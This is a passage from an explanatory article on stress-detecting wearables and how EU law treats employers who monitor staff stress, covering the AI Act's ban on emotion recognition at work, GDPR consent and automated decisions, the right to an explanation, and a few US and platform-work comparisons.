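The model's output alone isn't enough to base advice on. If a woman's watch reports stress while she climbs the stairs, it might be true that it would have stayed silent at a heart rate of 80, but that doesn't mean she should take the lift. One student drew this kind of conclusion from an explanation of a stress estimate and considered giving up walking. Telling the woman to do nothing if she feels well is less impressive than suggesting a breathing exercise, but it doesn't treat a healthy climb as a problem.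 Users can also improve the system by marking false alarms. MindScope's average performance rose from 61 to 68 percent as students corrected it, with most of the gain in the first eight days.

The last question is not about how the reading was produced, but it may matter most to someone whose employer supplied the watch, whether or not the law entitles them to an answer. Telling people once is not enough. Before the MindScope study, one student worried about how the app recorded background noise, and the researchers settled the concern by showing what their database stored. Some students later forgot what they had learned in the introductory session, until the app's detailed explanations reminded them. One had assumed the app collected little until it displayed phone calls and the radius of the student's movements, and reported being "amazed rather than uncomfortable". An employee who learned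 of the same collection from a manager's remark would probably be less comfortable.

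## What European law requires when an employer monitors stress

In the European Union, a firm is probably breaking the law if it gives its office staff wristbands that label each five-minute window "stressed" or "not stressed" and shows managers the results on a dashboard. If the wristbands performed like the detector in the earlier example, with stress in 5 percent of windows, the manager of a 20-person team would see about 355 alarms in an eight-hour day, 274 of them false. The practice would probably still be illegal if the wristbands were more accurate or their results were better explained.

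The two most relevant laws are the AI Act, which regulates AI systems according to the risk they pose, and the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which regulates the use of personal data.

### The ban on inferring emotions at work

Article 5 of the AI Act prohibits AI systems that infer people's emotions at work or in education, except for medical or safety reasons. The ban applies to both the firm that uses such a system and the company that sells it for this purpose. It has been in force since 2 February 2025. In *The Prohibition of AI Emotion Recognition Technologies in the Workplace*, Marassi (2025) calls this a significant milestone in protecting workers' fundamental rights.

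The European Commission, the EU's executive body, explains how it interprets the ban in its *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025). The guidelines are not binding, and only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the Act authoritatively. The Commission reads the ban as covering only inferences from biometric data, and its examples of biometric data include heartbeats and ECG. It does not mention skin conductance (EDA), but the Act's definition of biometric data includes physiological characteristics in general, so EDA should count too.

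The Commission interprets "workplace" broadly, so using the wristbands on contractors, volunteers, trainees or job applicants would also be illegal. A university could not use them to detect anxiety during an online exam either.

The ban might not cover a very simple device. The Act's definition of an AI system excludes programs that only follow rules written by people, so a wristband that sounds an alarm whenever heart rate passes 100 beats per minute may not be an AI system. A neural network or random forest trained on recordings is an AI system under this definition.

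### Is stress an emotion?

The AI Act's introductory recitals list happiness, anger, excitement and shame among the emotions, and exclude physical states such as pain and fatigue. Stress is in neither list, and whether the Act makes the wristbands illegal depends largely on whether stress counts as an emotion or a physical state.

The European Commission seems to regard stress monitoring as emotion recognition. It writes that general monitoring of stress levels at work does not qualify for the medical and safety exception to the ban, and such monitoring would not need an exception if the ban did not cover it. The Commission also counts "emotional arousal" as an emotion. Another of its examples is less clear, because it describes a device that measures anxiety "based on measured stress levels", which treats anxiety as the emotion and stress only as a measurement used to detect it.

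A manufacturer could argue that the wristband detects a physical state, like fatigue, rather than an emotion. The evidence partly supports this, because the sensors respond to bodily arousal. But a company that tells a court its device detects only bodily arousal can hardly keep selling it as a stress detector. The Act also defines emotion recognition by its purpose, and labeling people "stressed" on a dashboard suggests the purpose is to find out how they feel. Changing the label to "strain" might not help, since the Commission rejects attempts to get around the ban by calling anger an "attitude".

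Burnout is harder to classify because the Commission says that identifying sickness is not emotion recognition, but that a system intended to detect burnout or depression at work is still prohibited. These statements are consistent only if such a system detects the illness through emotions.

If stress counted as a health condition instead, the wristbands might fall into the Act's "high-risk" category, and firms could use them under strict rules. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026) include in this category a system that infers health data from the way patients walk and sorts them by stage of disease. A wristband that infers a health condition from workers' pulses and sorts them by it works in much the same way. But purely physical states such as pain and fatigue fall outside the high-risk rules for biometric systems, according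 to the law firm SRD Rechtsanwälte's *High-Risk AI under the EU AI Act*.

| If a stress reading counts as | Likely result for the firm under the AI Act |
|---|---|
| An emotion | Ban, unless the purpose is medical or safety |
| A health condition | No ban, but high-risk rules from December 2027 |
| A purely physical state, like fatigue | No ban and no high-risk rules for biometrics |

Even in the last case, the system would be high-risk if the firm used the readings to evaluate its employees, because the Act has a separate high-risk category for employment.

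### Pilots and firefighters

An airline may use AI to detect that a pilot is tired and suggest a break without relying on the safety exception, because fatigue is not an emotion. It needs the exception if the wristband it uses also flags stress.

The European Commission interprets that exception narrowly. "Safety" means protecting life and health, not preventing theft, and "medical" treatment requires a certified medical device. An employer may measure stress if high stress would create a specific danger, for example when someone works with dangerous machines or chemicals. A fire brigade could make a similar argument for crews inside a burning building.

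The employer would still have to show that the monitoring is strictly necessary and that no less intrusive method would work. It would have to limit the monitoring to a set period and to the people concerned, and it could not use the data to assess performance. The Commission suggests getting a written expert opinion first. An expert might object that carrying equipment up a staircase also makes a firefighter's heart race. If the detector cannot distinguish exertion from stress, it is hard to call it necessary for safety. Member states can also set stricter rules, including a ban on emotion recognition at work even for medical purposes.

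### What the employer has to tell people

Organisations that use emotion recognition legally, as the fire brigade might, must inform the people exposed to it no later than their first contact with the system. According to the European Commission's guidelines on this duty (2026), the notice only has to state that the system is operating and does not have to give reasons. Such a notice would not make the office firm's banned system legal.

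The GDPR also requires an employer to tell staff why it collects their data, who receives them and how long it keeps them. A worker would not learn who sees her readings from the AI Act's notice alone.

### Health data and consent

A record that someone was stressed at 10:35 is personal data and very likely health data. The GDPR's definition of health data includes information about mental health, and one of its recitals mentions physiological state. An employer may process health data only under a few exceptions, such as explicit consent, duties under employment law, or occupational medicine.

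Consent must be freely given, which is doubtful at work. An employee on probation cannot easily refuse a wristband when the manager who offers it will decide whether she stays. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national data protection authorities, therefore considers consent an unsuitable basis for most data processing at work. The European Commission nevertheless writes in a footnote that employers who use emotion recognition for medical or safety reasons will also need consent under data protection law, but it does not discuss whether employees can give it freely. Occupational medicine may be a better legal basis for a company doctor bound by confidentiality, but it would not justify a dashboard for managers.

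Consent cannot lift the AI Act's ban on inferring emotions at work either. In July 2026, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (European Parliament and Council, 2026) added a ban on AI-generated intimate images of real people that does not apply if the person freely and explicitly consents, but the workplace ban has no such exception.

### Decisions and the right to an explanation

Suppose the firm's software removes people from the well-paid evening shift once the wristband has flagged them on ten shifts in a month. The GDPR gives people the right, with a few exceptions, not to be subject to fully automated decisions that significantly affect them. This rule may still apply if a manager has to click "approve". The law firm Arthur Cox's *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects* summarises a 2023 ruling in which the Court of Justice held that a credit score is itself an automated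 decision if another company relies heavily on it. A court could treat a stress score the same way if managers almost always follow it. The exceptions are narrower for health data, and the firm would need explicit consent or a law based on substantial public interest.

Anyone subject to an automated decision can also demand meaningful information about the logic behind it. The Court of Justice of the European Union settled what this means in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), case C-203/22. An Austrian phone company had refused a woman a contract for 10 euros a month because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet. Dun & Bradstreet told her it had weighted certain data about her equally, and the score it sent her indicated good credit.

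The Court of Justice of the European Union ruled that she was entitled to a concise and intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles "actually applied" to her data. She must be able to understand which of her data the company used. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step is enough. The company must explain its system even if the system is complex. For a profile like hers, a court may find it sufficient for the company to explain to what extent different data would have changed the result.

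In the evening-shift case, neither a printout of the network's weights nor a bare list of SHAP values would pass this test. The firm would do better to tell her, "The wristband flagged you on 12 shifts in November. If it had flagged you on nine, you would have kept the evening shift. It used your pulse, skin conductance and movement." The firm would also have to explain why the wristband flagged those 12 shifts, which is the difficult part with a deep network. If it used a separate, simpler model to explain them, it would be describing a procedure that nobody had applied to her. The Court did not consider neural networks, but its wording suggests that an explanation has to be faithful to the procedure used, as well as plausible.

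A manufacturer cannot refuse to give an explanation just by calling its algorithm a trade secret. The company that owes the explanation must give the protected information to the data protection authority or a court, which then decides how much the worker may see. The worker can also demand her own readings and have incorrect data corrected. It is less clear how she would prove she was calm at 10:35, since nobody else knows how she felt.

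The AI Act adds a right to an explanation in Article 86. *EU AI Act Article 86*, a guide for firms from Agent Liability EU, points out that this right also applies when a manager makes the decision with the help of a high-risk system. The employer has to explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision. Both rights apply only to decisions with significant effects, so a worker who only wants to know why her wristband flagged her after she climbed the stairs probably cannot use either.

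### What applies in December 2026

The July 2026 regulation postponed most of the rules for high-risk systems because the technical standards and national authorities were not ready, but it kept the ban on inferring emotions at work. According to the law firm Reed Smith's *EU AI Act next level applies as of 2 August 2026*, enforcement of the prohibitions and transparency rules formally began on 2 August 2026.

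| Duty or right | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Ban on inferring emotions at work and in education | Applies since 2 February 2025 |
| Notice that emotion recognition is in use | Applies since 2 August 2026 |
| High-risk rules, including accuracy, human oversight and informing staff before use | Postponed to 2 December 2027 |
| Explanation under Article 86 of the AI Act | Applies since 2 August 2026, but with uncertain effect |
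| GDPR, including explanations of automated decisions | Applies since 2018 |

The effect of Article 86 is uncertain because it covers only high-risk systems, and the provision that classifies systems as high-risk is among those postponed. A worker who asked for an explanation under Article 86 today might be told that no system legally counts as high-risk yet.

The delay could also have a lasting effect, because a wristband model first sold before December 2027 can stay on sale without meeting the high-risk requirements, as long as its design does not change significantly. The ban has no such exemption for existing models.

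Couriers and drivers who work through apps have additional protection. The EU's directive on platform work forbids platforms from using automated systems to process data on workers' "emotional or psychological state". That wording seems to include stress, whether or not stress is an emotion. Member states had until 2 December 2026 to write the directive into national law.

### If only the worker sees the result

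The firm might redesign the system so that readings appear only on each worker's phone. The European Commission accepts something similar for call centres, which may use emotion recognition to train staff if the results are not shared with human resources and do not affect the working relationship. But it also says that employers may not use emotion recognition to assess well-being, and the Act has no exception for private results. A wristband meant to help staff manage stress falls between these examples, so the redesign would reduce the firm's legal risk but not remove it.

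Team averages would not keep individual readings private. Suppose five people are stressed 40 percent of the time on average, and the figure falls to 35 percent in a week when one is away. If the other four are as stressed as usual, the manager can calculate that the absent colleague is usually stressed 60 percent of the time.

### A watch bought privately

The workplace ban does not apply to someone who buys a watch for her own use, but it could apply if her employer required her to wear it. The European Commission makes the same distinction for language apps, which may recognise the emotions of a private learner but not those of students whose school requires the app.

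The manufacturer may still face the high-risk rules from December 2027. *Brussels Orders Algorithms*, from heise online, reports that the draft guidelines classify AI in smartwatches as high-risk if it detects feelings using data such as heart rate. The law firm Stephenson Harwood's *EU AI Act update* gives a wearable that infers mood as an example of a system whose users must receive a notice. The organisation using the system must give this notice, but a private wearer is not an organisation, so it is unclear who would have to inform her.

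In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) looks mainly at what a manufacturer claims and how risky the product is. Its policy on general wellness devices is not to enforce medical device rules for low-risk products marketed only to support a healthy lifestyle, for example by helping users manage stress. A company can therefore sell a stress score without first proving to the FDA that the score measures stress. A product marketed to diagnose an anxiety disorder would normally need to meet the rules for medical devices. The policy covers the sale of devices, not how employers use the readings.

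### A ban or a duty to explain?

One reason to ban employers from monitoring stress, rather than allow it as long as they explain the readings, is that the technology is unreliable. The Act's recitals mention limited reliability, a lack of specificity and poor generalisation, and studies of stress detectors show all three. Better detectors would weaken this reason, but the imbalance of power between employer and employee would remain. A more accurate wristband would also reveal more about employees without making it easier for them to refuse to wear it.

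An explanation also helps less at work than at home. A woman can ignore a false alarm on her own watch, but to dispute the same alarm with her manager, she has to reveal more than the sensor recorded by telling him why her heart was racing. The reason might be a pregnancy, a panic disorder or a call from her divorce lawyer. The European Commission adds that continuous monitoring with wearables may itself increase stress at work.

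Critics of the ban can argue that it stops employers from looking for early signs of burnout in staff who would welcome the help. The ban also relies on a doubtful distinction between stress and fatigue, which affect some of the same signals. It doesn't cover software that infers emotions from employees' emails, though many people would find that at least as intrusive as a wristband. A duty to explain could cover all of these systems without requiring a definition of emotion.

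The objection about emails is a reason to extend the ban rather than drop it. Burnout is a serious problem, but an employer can look for overload in overtime records or survey staff anonymously. Both are less intrusive than a wristband, and in a survey staff can directly report the feelings that the sensors miss. Explanations are a better alternative to a ban when only the worker sees the readings and she can take the wristband off without anyone at work knowing.
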